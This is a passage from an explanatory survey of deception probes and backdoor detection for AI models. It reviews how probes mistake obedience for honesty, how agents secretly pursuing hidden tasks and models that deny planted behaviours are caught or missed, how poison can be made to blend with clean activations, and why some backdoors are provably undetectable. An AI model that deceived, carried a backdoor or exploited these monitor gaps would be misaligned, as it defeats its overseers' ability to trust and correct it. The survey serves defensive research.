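Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probes promising but insufficient as a robust defence. The probe gave high scores to honest confessions of earlier deception, as a detector of deception-related text would, and to some honest responses for no apparent reason. GPT-4o, a language model that read only the transcripts, did about as well as the best probes. The errors also depended on the training contrast. Apollo Research reports that the probe trained on role-play separated deceptive responses from honest ones but not from ordinary chat. A probe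 that read activations after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive separated deceptive responses from ordinary chat almost perfectly.

### What the labels record

In the instruction contrast, the training examples need not contain any lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure with two system prompts, the text that sets up a conversation. One tells the model to "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The same factual statement follows each prompt as the model's response, and the probe learns to tell from the activations which prompt preceded the statement. It uses all but the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of the statement, so it cannot rely on whether the completed statement is true.

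The label therefore records an instruction. The model may intend to deceive when it follows that instruction, but it may also be playing an untrustworthy character, or the prompt may simply contain the word "deceptive", and these can't be told apart from the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tests five probes trained on instruction pairs on two datasets. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive examples have identical answers and differ only in the system prompt, and four of the five probes scored an AUROC above 0.95. In a role-playing dataset, where the deception lies in what the model says, the best probe scored 0.706. Apollo Research's probe reached 0.964 on role-playing with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so model size may explain part of the drop.

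Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B while varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive and not particular content. The result shows that the wording of the instruction pair strongly affects AUROC, but it is weak evidence that the probes detect intention. The instruction is the only thing that differs between the two classes, so changing it was likely to change the probe most.

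On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, Natarajan and colleagues' default probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the system prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer. The researchers suggest that it may score the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

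*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tests a similar explanation directly. In its compliance test, the model is asked a question such as "What is 7+6?" and told to answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer appears in square brackets. A probe for truth should still rank the correct answer as more truthful, while a probe for obedience would rank the wrong answer higher.

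They also had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first version, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed the character's prompt, so a probe could tell them apart by detecting the prompt. In the second version, both followed the character's prompt. The table shows the AUROC for selected linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

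| Training contrast | Characters, different prompts | Characters, same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Repeating or contradicting the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True or false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
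| Facts, some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so truthful answers are not always obedient ones. The probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data with that problem in mind. The result on the characters is more informative, because the training data included none. However, these tests count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Someone who regards a flat-earther's answer as sincere role-play would not want a deception probe to flag it.

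Ordinary validation may not reveal that a probe has learned the wrong contrast. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had models play a game in which they should tell an ally a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so training a probe on ally conversations to detect one also trains it to detect the other. With a rival, they are always opposite, so if this probe has an AUROC of a for the true bit, it must have an AUROC of 1 − a for the required answer.

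Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals. Probes fitted on its ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear rule could still extract the bit. However, these probes had about twice as many training examples, and they may have relied on a copy of the bit, since the prompt stated it. In another experiment, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were both 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

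### Style and the number of directions

Probes can also depend on the style of their training text. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested linear probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when Kumar changed the style of the text. Probes trained on varied styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles left out of training. Kumar attributes the collapse to narrow training data.

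Kumar also rejects the hypothesis that deception lies along one direction, because a single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80, while probes that used five or more dimensions recovered the signal. But every linear probe, including those that scored 0.998, projects the activations onto a single direction, so some direction does separate the clean data. The lower figures show that the one direction Kumar isolated for this test does not capture the signal, but not that a linear probe must fail.

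A separate problem is that one probe may not cover several kinds of deception. Suppose honest activations follow a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, with coordinates x and y. Fabrication raises the mean of x by 3, and omission raises the mean of y by 3. A probe on x catches 75% of fabrications at a 1% false positive rate, as in the running example, but only 1% of omissions, because omission doesn't change the distribution of x.

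A developer who trains one linear probe on an equal mix of the two would get the average direction, (x + y)/√2. Each kind of deception shifts this score by 3/√2 = 2.12 instead of 3, so the probe catches Φ(2.12 − 2.33) = 42% of each. More data would not help, because linear discriminant analysis gives this same direction even with unlimited examples. The optimal score is the likelihood ratio for the mixture, which is proportional to e³ˣ + e³ʸ and is large when either coordinate is large. Developers can come very close to this optimum by running both dedicated probes and raising an alarm if either passes its threshold. Each probe must use a stricter threshold of 2.57 to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, and the pair catches 67% of each kind.

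Averaging lowers the catch rate more as the number of perpendicular directions grows, as the next table shows. All catch rates are at an overall false positive rate of 1%.

| Kinds of deception | AUROC, average direction | Caught, average direction | Caught, separate probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.933 | 42% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.856 | 20% | 58% |
| 9 | 0.760 | 9% | 48% |

In real models the directions seem to be partly shared. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared cases where Llama-3.1-70B followed an order to deceive with cases where it deceived because the scenario gave it an incentive. The cosine between the two directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. If the two directions in the example were 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5), a probe for one kind would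 catch 20% of the other, and a probe on the average direction would catch 61% of each.

Luikham's probes transferred better than this simple model predicts. Those trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, and the best AUROC in the other direction was 0.918. Luikham suggests that probes trained on subtler examples may generalise better. The asymmetry could also arise because an instruction produces a larger shift, which any probe pointing roughly the right way would detect more easily. Probes that had to classify the type of deception did much worse. After training on instructed examples, they correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, though they labelled nearly all honest responses correctly.

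Natarajan and colleagues also found more than one direction, but fewer than the 16 kinds of deception they tested. They wrote instruction pairs for each kind, and the scores of the resulting probes fell into four groups. Evasion, exaggeration and forgery, for example, produced very similar probes, while counterfeit produced a distinct one. Across ten test sets, the default probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 and the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set raised the mean to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they used the test results to choose. The probe rankings were still fairly stable when they chose on half of each set and tested on the other half.

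### Deception without false statements

Some deception probes are truth probes, which flag statements that the model represents as false. But a person can deceive without saying anything they believe is false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of Mr Bronston, who was asked at a court hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, which was true but concealed the accounts he had held himself.

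Berger trained truth probes for three small models on thousands of isolated statements, then tested them on 97 questions. Each question had an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that was not false. The probes flagged 79–84% of the false answers but only 47–57% of the misleading ones. They also flagged 18–28% of the honest answers, so even some of the flags on misleading answers have little to do with deception.

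When Berger trained the probes on statements that answered a question in a short dialogue, the probes flagged 64–82% of the misleading answers and fewer of the honest ones. The probes may have begun to detect deceptiveness, but one result suggests they may have detected irrelevant answers instead. For the model Mistral-7B, the dialogue probe flagged 82% of misleading answers and only 65% of false ones. Many of the misleading answers avoid the question, so a probe that detected irrelevance would flag them too. For instance, the answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats describes the prey of African predators.

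### Transfer across languages, models and tasks

Other experiments show transfer that would be hard to explain if every probe had learned only the quirks of its training set. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained a probe on English lies about capital cities in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The probe separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000, even after Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the deceptive ones.

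Nyoma also tested transfer between three families of models. Activations from different models are not directly comparable, so Nyoma described each one by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 fixed prompts. The mean AUROC was 0.933 when the probe moved to another family, and 0.821 when the way of eliciting the lie changed as well. The second result is more useful because all the lies in the language test came from the same role-play template, which a probe could have recognised instead of deception. When the prompts were padded, transfer to and from one of the three models, Phi-3, collapsed or reversed. Nyoma could not tell whether prompt length explained the earlier success or the padding itself had disturbed the model.

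In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found that a probe can fail to transfer even when its training data contain a direction that would. They trained probes on role-playing responses from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on reports about insider trading, with an AUROC of 0.706. They then computed the principal components of the training activations, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and restricted the probe to a few of them. When they used labelled insider-trading examples to choose the components, the AUROC rose to 0.929, although the probe's weights were still trained only on role-play.

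A language model could make much of this selection without any insider-trading labels. It read the examples at the two ends of each component and judged whether the contrast between them would carry over to other settings. The 19 components with the top rating gave an AUROC of 0.881. On sandbagging, the same method raised the AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.662, while selection with labelled sandbagging examples reached 0.832.

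In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of broader training data. They trained probes for open-weight models of up to frontier scale on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half of the conversations contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. They then tested the probes on AI agents that carried out one task for a user while secretly pursuing another. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

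On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. This advantage is clearer than in the earlier *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, where giving a monitor access to probe scores brought only weak gains. The harmless cases included steps that agents took before they began to pursue a secret task already in their prompt, which makes it harder for a probe to score well just by detecting the instruction. Performance was still improving at the full size of the training set. However, the researchers chose the threshold for a 1% false positive rate using the test data itself, and they warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. Their probes also target only statements that a model believes to be false,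 so they don't cover Mr Bronston's kind of deception.

### Narrow data or the wrong geometry?

Most of the failures seem to result from narrow training data. Perpendicular directions can reduce a probe's AUROC to 0.5 but no lower. Natarajan and colleagues' score of 0.374 means that the deceptive cases shifted backwards along the probe's direction, as they would if the probe had learned obedience and the model was following instructions when it lied. Jayabahu's 0.006 instead measures how well the probes ranked the secret bit when every answer was false, but it is also what one would expect from probes that had learned the required answer rather than the truth. In von Klinski and colleagues' experiments and Jayabahu's, examples that separated truth from obedience restored a high AUROC with a probe that was still linear.

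Cooney and colleagues made a similar comparison using models fine-tuned to have a secret behaviour and deny it. They confirmed from the models' written reasoning that the models knew about the behaviour. On these models, detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.65, down from 0.81–0.85 when the researchers simply prompted the original models to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their more broadly trained probes on seven of these models and one of their own, and the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of the eight. These results can't be attributed to the broader training data alone, because the researchers had also changed the probe's design, and a simple measure of how readily each model would admit to lying did about equally well.

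The success of broader training does not show that there is only one direction. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of their ten sets, so a linear rule works for each kind of deception separately, as it would in the example with fabrication and omission. A better test is whether one linear probe, trained on everything, does as well as more flexible ones. On most of the larger models that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied, four probe designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. But a gap of that size can mean many more missed cases. In the two-direction example, the average probe's AUROC is only about 0.04 below that of the two-probe rule, yet it catches 42% of deceptive cases instead of 67%. The gap was wider on Kimi K3, one of the largest models, where an ensemble of linear probes scored 0.89 and two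 designs that combined information across many tokens and layers scored 0.98. Those designs also had access to more activations, so the gap could reflect the extra information as well as the limits of a linear rule.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception they fear most and use a probe matched to each. This would recover much of what averaging loses, but the organisation has to name the kinds in advance. A kind of deception whose direction is perpendicular to all the chosen probes would trigger an alarm no more often than honest responses do (1% of the time).

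## What must be assumed to detect a backdoor?

Many backdoors begin with data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters examples in a model's training data. In a simple attack on an image classifier, the attacker sets one pixel to a fixed colour in some pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". The coloured pixel is the trigger. A classifier trained on data that includes these pictures still recognises ordinary trucks, so it passes the usual accuracy tests, but it classifies most trucks with the coloured pixel as deer. The attack needs few examples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found that 250 poisoned images could make a classifier get more than 90% of triggered test images wrong on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes.

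Researchers who train deception probes can stage examples of deception, but someone looking for a backdoor usually has no example of the trigger and doesn't know whether a trigger exists. Backdoor detection methods therefore rely on assumptions about how poisoned examples, triggers or backdoored models differ from ordinary data and models.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues assumed that poisoned examples differ from clean ones in the classifier's activations, even if the images look ordinary. The classifier has to use the trigger to predict the attacker's label, so training should amplify any trace of it.

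Their algorithm starts by training a classifier on the suspect data. For each label, it records the activations of every example with that label at a late layer, subtracts their average, and finds the direction v along which these centred activations vary most. An example's score is the square of its component along v. The developer chooses an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest scores, and trains a new classifier on the rest.

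Because the algorithm removes a fixed number of examples, it cannot detect whether a dataset contains poison. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. If one class contains 250 poisoned images and the others contain none, at least 3,500 of the 3,750 images it removes are harmless.

The theory behind the method concerns a class with a poisoned share ε. Let D be the distribution of its clean activations and W that of its poisoned ones. The whole class then follows the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW, with mean μ_F, and v is the top eigenvector of F's covariance matrix, the direction of greatest variance. D and W are ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t > 0 satisfies

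Pr_D[|⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| > t] < ε and Pr_W[|⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| < t] < ε.

A threshold on the algorithm's score has a false positive rate below ε and a true positive rate above 1 − ε.

Tran and colleagues proved that D and W are ε-spectrally separable if neither population has a variance above σ² in any direction and their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart. That distance is about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned and about 24σ when 1% is. A smaller group of poisoned examples has to lie further away because it has less effect on the variance of the whole class.

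The 5% case shows how the proof works. The squared distance between the means is 120σ², which adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 120σ² = 5.7σ² to the variance along the line joining them. Variation within the two populations adds at most σ² in any direction, so the direction v must lie close to that line, and the means are at least 9.9σ apart along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance, at most 5% of each population lies more than 4.5σ from its own mean. A threshold just fits between the two groups because 2 × 4.5σ = 9σ is less than 9.9σ.

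The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work at distances below 11σ. Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst-case distribution with a given variance, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant. If both populations are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, and data are unlimited, means 4σ apart are enough at 5%.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the method nearly always worked. Before the removal step, the classifiers put between 74% and 99.9% of triggered test images in the attacker's class. After removal, at most seven poisoned images remained in attacks that began with 500, and up to 57 remained in attacks that began with 250. Even so, the attack's success rate on the new classifier was always within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a classifier trained on clean data. The method also worked when the researchers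 merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets" to increase the variation among clean images. It did not work on the raw pixels, where the trigger's signal was too weak.

### Harmless variation and the Gaussian assumption

The σ in the lemma is the largest standard deviation in any direction, including directions unrelated to the trigger. Suppose 1% of a class is poisoned, the clean and poisoned means are 4 units apart, and clean activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them. The poison raises the variance along that line only from 1 to 1.16. If clean images vary slightly more than this in some other direction, for instance because of lighting, the algorithm will score images by lighting. Its ranking may then be no better than chance, although a probe trained on labelled examples would have an AUROC of 0.998 on the same activations.

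Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this was common. When they poisoned CIFAR-10 with 500 images carrying a one-pixel trigger, spectral signatures reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250 images, the rate fell only from 89% to 88%. With 125, it rose from 63% to 83%, because the algorithm removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in place.

SPECTRE first reduces the activations to their k directions of greatest variance. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples and rescales the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. This rescaling plays the same role as the factor Σ⁻¹ in linear discriminant analysis. Finally, it computes a score that gives extra weight to directions in which the rescaled data still vary unusually. SPECTRE lowered the success rate of the one-pixel attacks to 0.1% or less.

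The defender has to estimate the clean covariance from data that include the poison. Hayase and colleagues use an estimator with a guarantee for Gaussian data of which an unknown fraction ε may be arbitrary. The number of examples it requires grows as d²/ε², where d is the number of activations. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 4,096 activations and 5% poison would require 6.7 billion examples, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. Even 20 dimensions would require 160,000. The guarantee is a reason to think the method is sound, but it doesn't extend to the results on CIFAR-10.

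The Gaussian assumption also affects the choice of k. In one attack with 500 poisoned images, SPECTRE worked only with k at 55 or below, because clean activations in the remaining directions were too irregular for the estimator. In another attack with 31 poisoned images, k had to be at least 85 to include the direction in which the poison differed. Hayase and colleagues therefore tried many values of k and kept the one with the highest average outlier score, which removed at least 87% of the poison in every attack they tested. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that the rescaling is also essential in theory. It constructs cases that satisfy the assumptions of a guarantee for SPECTRE, but in which filtering never lowers the poisoned share if it omits the rescaling or uses an ordinary estimate of the covariance.

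*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes stronger Gaussian assumptions. Its detector, SCAn, treats an image's activations as the sum of an identity vector for its class, such as a person's face, and a variation vector for things like pose and expression. It assumes that both vectors are Gaussian and that the variation has the same covariance in every class. After estimating that covariance from a small clean dataset, SCAn uses a likelihood-ratio test with estimated parameters to test whether two Gaussians fit a class's activations much better than one. On a dataset of traffic signs, SCAn detected 99.5% of classes poisoned by conventional attacks, with no false positives.

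A shared covariance is plausible for faces, since people smile and turn their heads in similar ways. It is less plausible for a class like "pets", where two Gaussians may fit better than one even in clean data. Tang and colleagues cite Wilks' theorem for how SCAn's test statistic behaves on clean classes, but its usual conditions fail when a test compares one component with two. In practice, SCAn flags a class if its statistic is far above the median for all classes, which works only if most classes are clean.

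### Planted triggers and natural features

The activations of a class may show that it contains two groups, but not whether an attacker created one of them. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this problem affects every method because, without assumptions about the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

In one demonstration, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. The resulting classifier was more likely to label any picture "cat" if they added a hat to it. But each altered training image was a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat, and could have been a real photograph. An attacker may not need to change the data at all. Classifiers trained on the ordinary ImageNet often label a picture "tennis ball" if someone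 adds a small tennis ball to it, and earlier research found that deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10.

Suppose an attacker produces a dataset that honest photographers could also have produced. A detector given only the dataset must classify it the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. More computing power doesn't help, because the two datasets are identical. To prefer one classification, the defender must assume something about how often cats wear hats in honest data, or about what attackers do. The likelihood ratio compares the distributions of honest and attacked data, and both are unknown.

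This shows that detection requires an assumption, but some assumptions may be very reasonable. For example, if a thousand cat photos in a training set showed the same hat at the same angle, few people would think it a coincidence. Khaddaj and colleagues sort the assumptions behind existing defences into four families and describe a way each can fail.

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE are among the detectors that assume latent separability, meaning that clean and poisoned examples can be told apart by the model's activations. An attacker who knows that a detector assumes this can design poisoned examples whose activations mix with those of clean examples.

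Other defences rely on assumptions about the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse, for example, relies on triggers being small, and searches for the smallest change that makes a model assign images of every kind to one class. A hat used as a trigger is large but inconspicuous, so it would escape this search.

A defender can instead assume that poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones. This is likely to be true of trucks labelled as deer. It can fail if the attacker adds the trigger only to correctly labelled images, since a picture of a deer with one altered pixel still helps the model learn to recognize deer.

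The remaining family concerns the clean data, and assumes that a model can classify it accurately using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. Defenders can then train separate models on different parts of the data, combine their votes, and certify that no attack below a given size could have changed the result. But many features that matter for accuracy are rare in real datasets, so a defender who wants to keep the model accurate can certify it only against small attacks.

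### Is the trigger the strongest feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k of its training examples have it. The output here measures how strongly the model favours the label each example has in the dataset. The feature's strength at k is

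s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more such example. If p training examples carry the trigger, the assumption is that at some fixed fraction of p the trigger is stronger, by a margin, than every other feature that p examples share.

To estimate feature strength, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's output on each example from which training examples it saw. If the formula is accurate enough and the trigger is the strongest feature, the p poisoned examples are the group of that size whose members most raise the model's output on one another. Finding that group exactly is computationally infeasible, and p is unknown, so they ran an approximate search for several group sizes and removed the examples it selected most often.

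The table shows the retrained classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 images containing a trigger. Accuracy on clean images was about 87% without any defence, so accuracy in the mid-80s on images with a trigger means the backdoor is gone.

| Attack and poisoned share | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 85.1% |
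| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | not reported | 83.7% |
| Right labels, images made hard to classify, 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 84.8% |
| Right labels, trigger only, 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 84.7% |

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE did much worse here than in their designers' experiments, although all three teams used CIFAR-10. Whether poisoned examples can be separated from clean ones evidently depends on details such as the network and the trigger. An earlier defence, based on the assumption that training on poisoned examples doesn't help a model classify clean ones, slightly beat the new method on six of eight attacks. It did worse on the two that only added a trigger to correctly labelled images, where that assumption is least plausible. The new method lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

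Khaddaj and colleagues justify their assumption by pointing out that a successful backdoor must be strong somewhere. The trigger has no effect when the model is trained without poisoned examples and works when it is trained with all p of them, so the output must rise steeply at some number k of poisoned examples between 0 and p. However, the assumption requires the trigger to be strong at one particular fraction of p, and the rise may come earlier. In one of their eight attacks, models trained on half of the data had already learned the trigger fully, so further poisoned examples made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The estimated strengths identified the poisoned examples with an AUROC of only 0.609, which rose to 0.993 when the researchers used random subsets of 30% instead of 50%. But they noticed the failure because they knew which examples were poisoned, and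 a defender wouldn't know that.

The argument about natural features also applies to this assumption. Every dataset, poisoned or not, has a strongest feature, and a clean dataset that happened to contain many cats in hats would get the same scores as a poisoned copy. Khaddaj and colleagues reply, in effect, that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer removing the weaker one. This changes the aim from finding what an attacker planted to finding what would give an attacker the most control. That may be sensible for someone who wants a robust classifier, but it is less useful to an investigator who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the data. It also puts rare but legitimate examples at risk of removal, because a few pictures of an unusual dog breed can greatly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, which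 makes the breed a strong feature by the definition above.

### What cryptography rules out

So far the attacker has controlled only part of the data, but a company that trains a model for a client controls all of the data and the training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that such a company can hide a backdoor from any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. Whoever holds the backdoor's secret key can change the model's output on any input by altering that input slightly.

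One theorem covers clients who can query the model but not look inside it. Like nearly all of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient tester can distinguish from the original by making queries. Without the key, a tester can't find even one input on which the two models differ. Seeing examples of altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

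A second theorem covers clients who can inspect all the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Cryptographers rely on such problems for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The theorem applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws the hidden layer of a shallow network at random and trains only the output layer. The company can run this method faithfully on the client's data and tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of network with one random hidden layer, assuming it is hard to find a small hidden pattern in random data. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE must fail on these backdoors, because detecting them would solve the problems assumed to be hard.

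In the hat example, the poisoned dataset contains no evidence of tampering because it is identical to an honest one. A backdoored network of this kind, however, may differ from an honest network in a way that a detector with unlimited computing power could find. The total variation distance between the distributions of backdoored and honest networks can therefore be large, so the upper bound it sets on accuracy can be high even when every practical detector does little better than guessing.

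The result about inspecting weights covers only shallow networks with random features, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. It doesn't show that someone who fine-tunes a language model on poisoned text can hide the backdoor from an inspector. They suggest that data poisoning is unlikely to produce undetectable backdoors, because of spectral signatures. But if the cryptographic assumptions are correct, no efficient method can detect every backdoor in every kind of model, so any guarantee has to assume limits on either the attacker or the model.

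Clients can also try to prevent or disable backdoors without detecting them. They can demand proof that the company trained the model correctly, including how it chose random numbers. Or they can add noise to each input and average the model's outputs, but this works only if they know roughly how much the attacker will alter an input.

### Backdoors in language models

Most of the experiments above used small image classifiers with a fixed visual trigger. In a language model the trigger may be a word, a writing style or a topic, and the planted behaviour may be a tone or a bias. The defender often has the model but not its training data.

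Where the data are available, spectral signatures still work to some extent. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) poisoned two models that summarise computer code, so that a trigger in the code made them say the code loads safely from disk. They then applied spectral signatures with the usual settings, which use the ten directions of greatest variance, removed the flagged examples and retrained the models. The attacks then failed completely when 1% of the examples had been poisoned, but at 10% two of the three kinds of trigger still worked every time.

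This is the opposite of what the lemma implies, since a larger poisoned share should be easier to find. The reason is probably that the attacks succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned, so a defence that removes nine tenths of a 10% poisoning still leaves enough for the attack to work. At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, Le and colleagues found almost no correlation between the true positive rate and whether the defence stopped the attack. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a much better predictor.

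The best number of directions also depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average when the defence used ten or more directions and 98% of the time when it used fewer. At 5%, fewer directions were slightly better. Le and colleagues suggest telling high rates from low ones by comparing the model's performance on ordinary and triggered test data, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered data.

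*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes several other methods, which look for a trigger in each input as it arrives. ONION deletes one word at a time and checks whether the remaining text is more predictable to a language model, which assumes that the trigger is out of place. Chain-of-Scrutiny asks the model to write out its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, which assumes that the backdoor changes the answer without producing a convincing argument for it.

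*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines an out-of-place trigger more precisely, for models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Its method, UNMASK, hides each word in turn and combines the word's influence on the answer with the probability that someone inserted it independently of its context. Across 40 combinations of model and attack, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered inputs at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 54.8% for the best alternative. The two kinds of attack tested may fit this assumption of independence well, but a trigger such as a politician's name in a question about politics would not, because the name belongs there.

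Detectors that examine a whole model need assumptions of their own. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents AttenTD, which distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones by assuming that certain attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) in a backdoored model focus on the trigger regardless of context. *BackFlush* (2026) relies on the observation that a model with a backdoor learns a new one faster than a clean model does, so it needs a clean model for comparison. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner needs neither a clean model nor the training data. It assumes that the model has memorised some of its poisoned examples and will reproduce them when it generates text freely. It then looks for strings that recur in this text and tests whether they affect the model as a trigger would.

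According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

Two later experiments used backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the scanner on 18 models that had learned to give biased answers throughout a particular task. The scanner extracted fragments of the biased content from all 18, but it found no trigger, because none existed, and flagged no model. Its median detection score was 0.14 for the poisoned models and 0.17 for clean ones. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional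 series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, so the scanner, which relies on the assumption about memorised examples, had little relevant text to use.

Another approach is to detect the moment when the backdoor takes effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also reports that linear probes detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when models with planted triggers were about to misbehave, even though the training examples for some of the probes contained no information about the trigger. Like deception probes, these probes depend on transfer from their training examples. They also work only if the trigger appears while they are running, so they can't show before deployment that a model has no backdoor.

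Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for *ToxScreen*, the broadest test so far. They criticise earlier studies for giving the defender a clean reference model, trusted data or facts about the trigger. Their own defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but not what triggers it.

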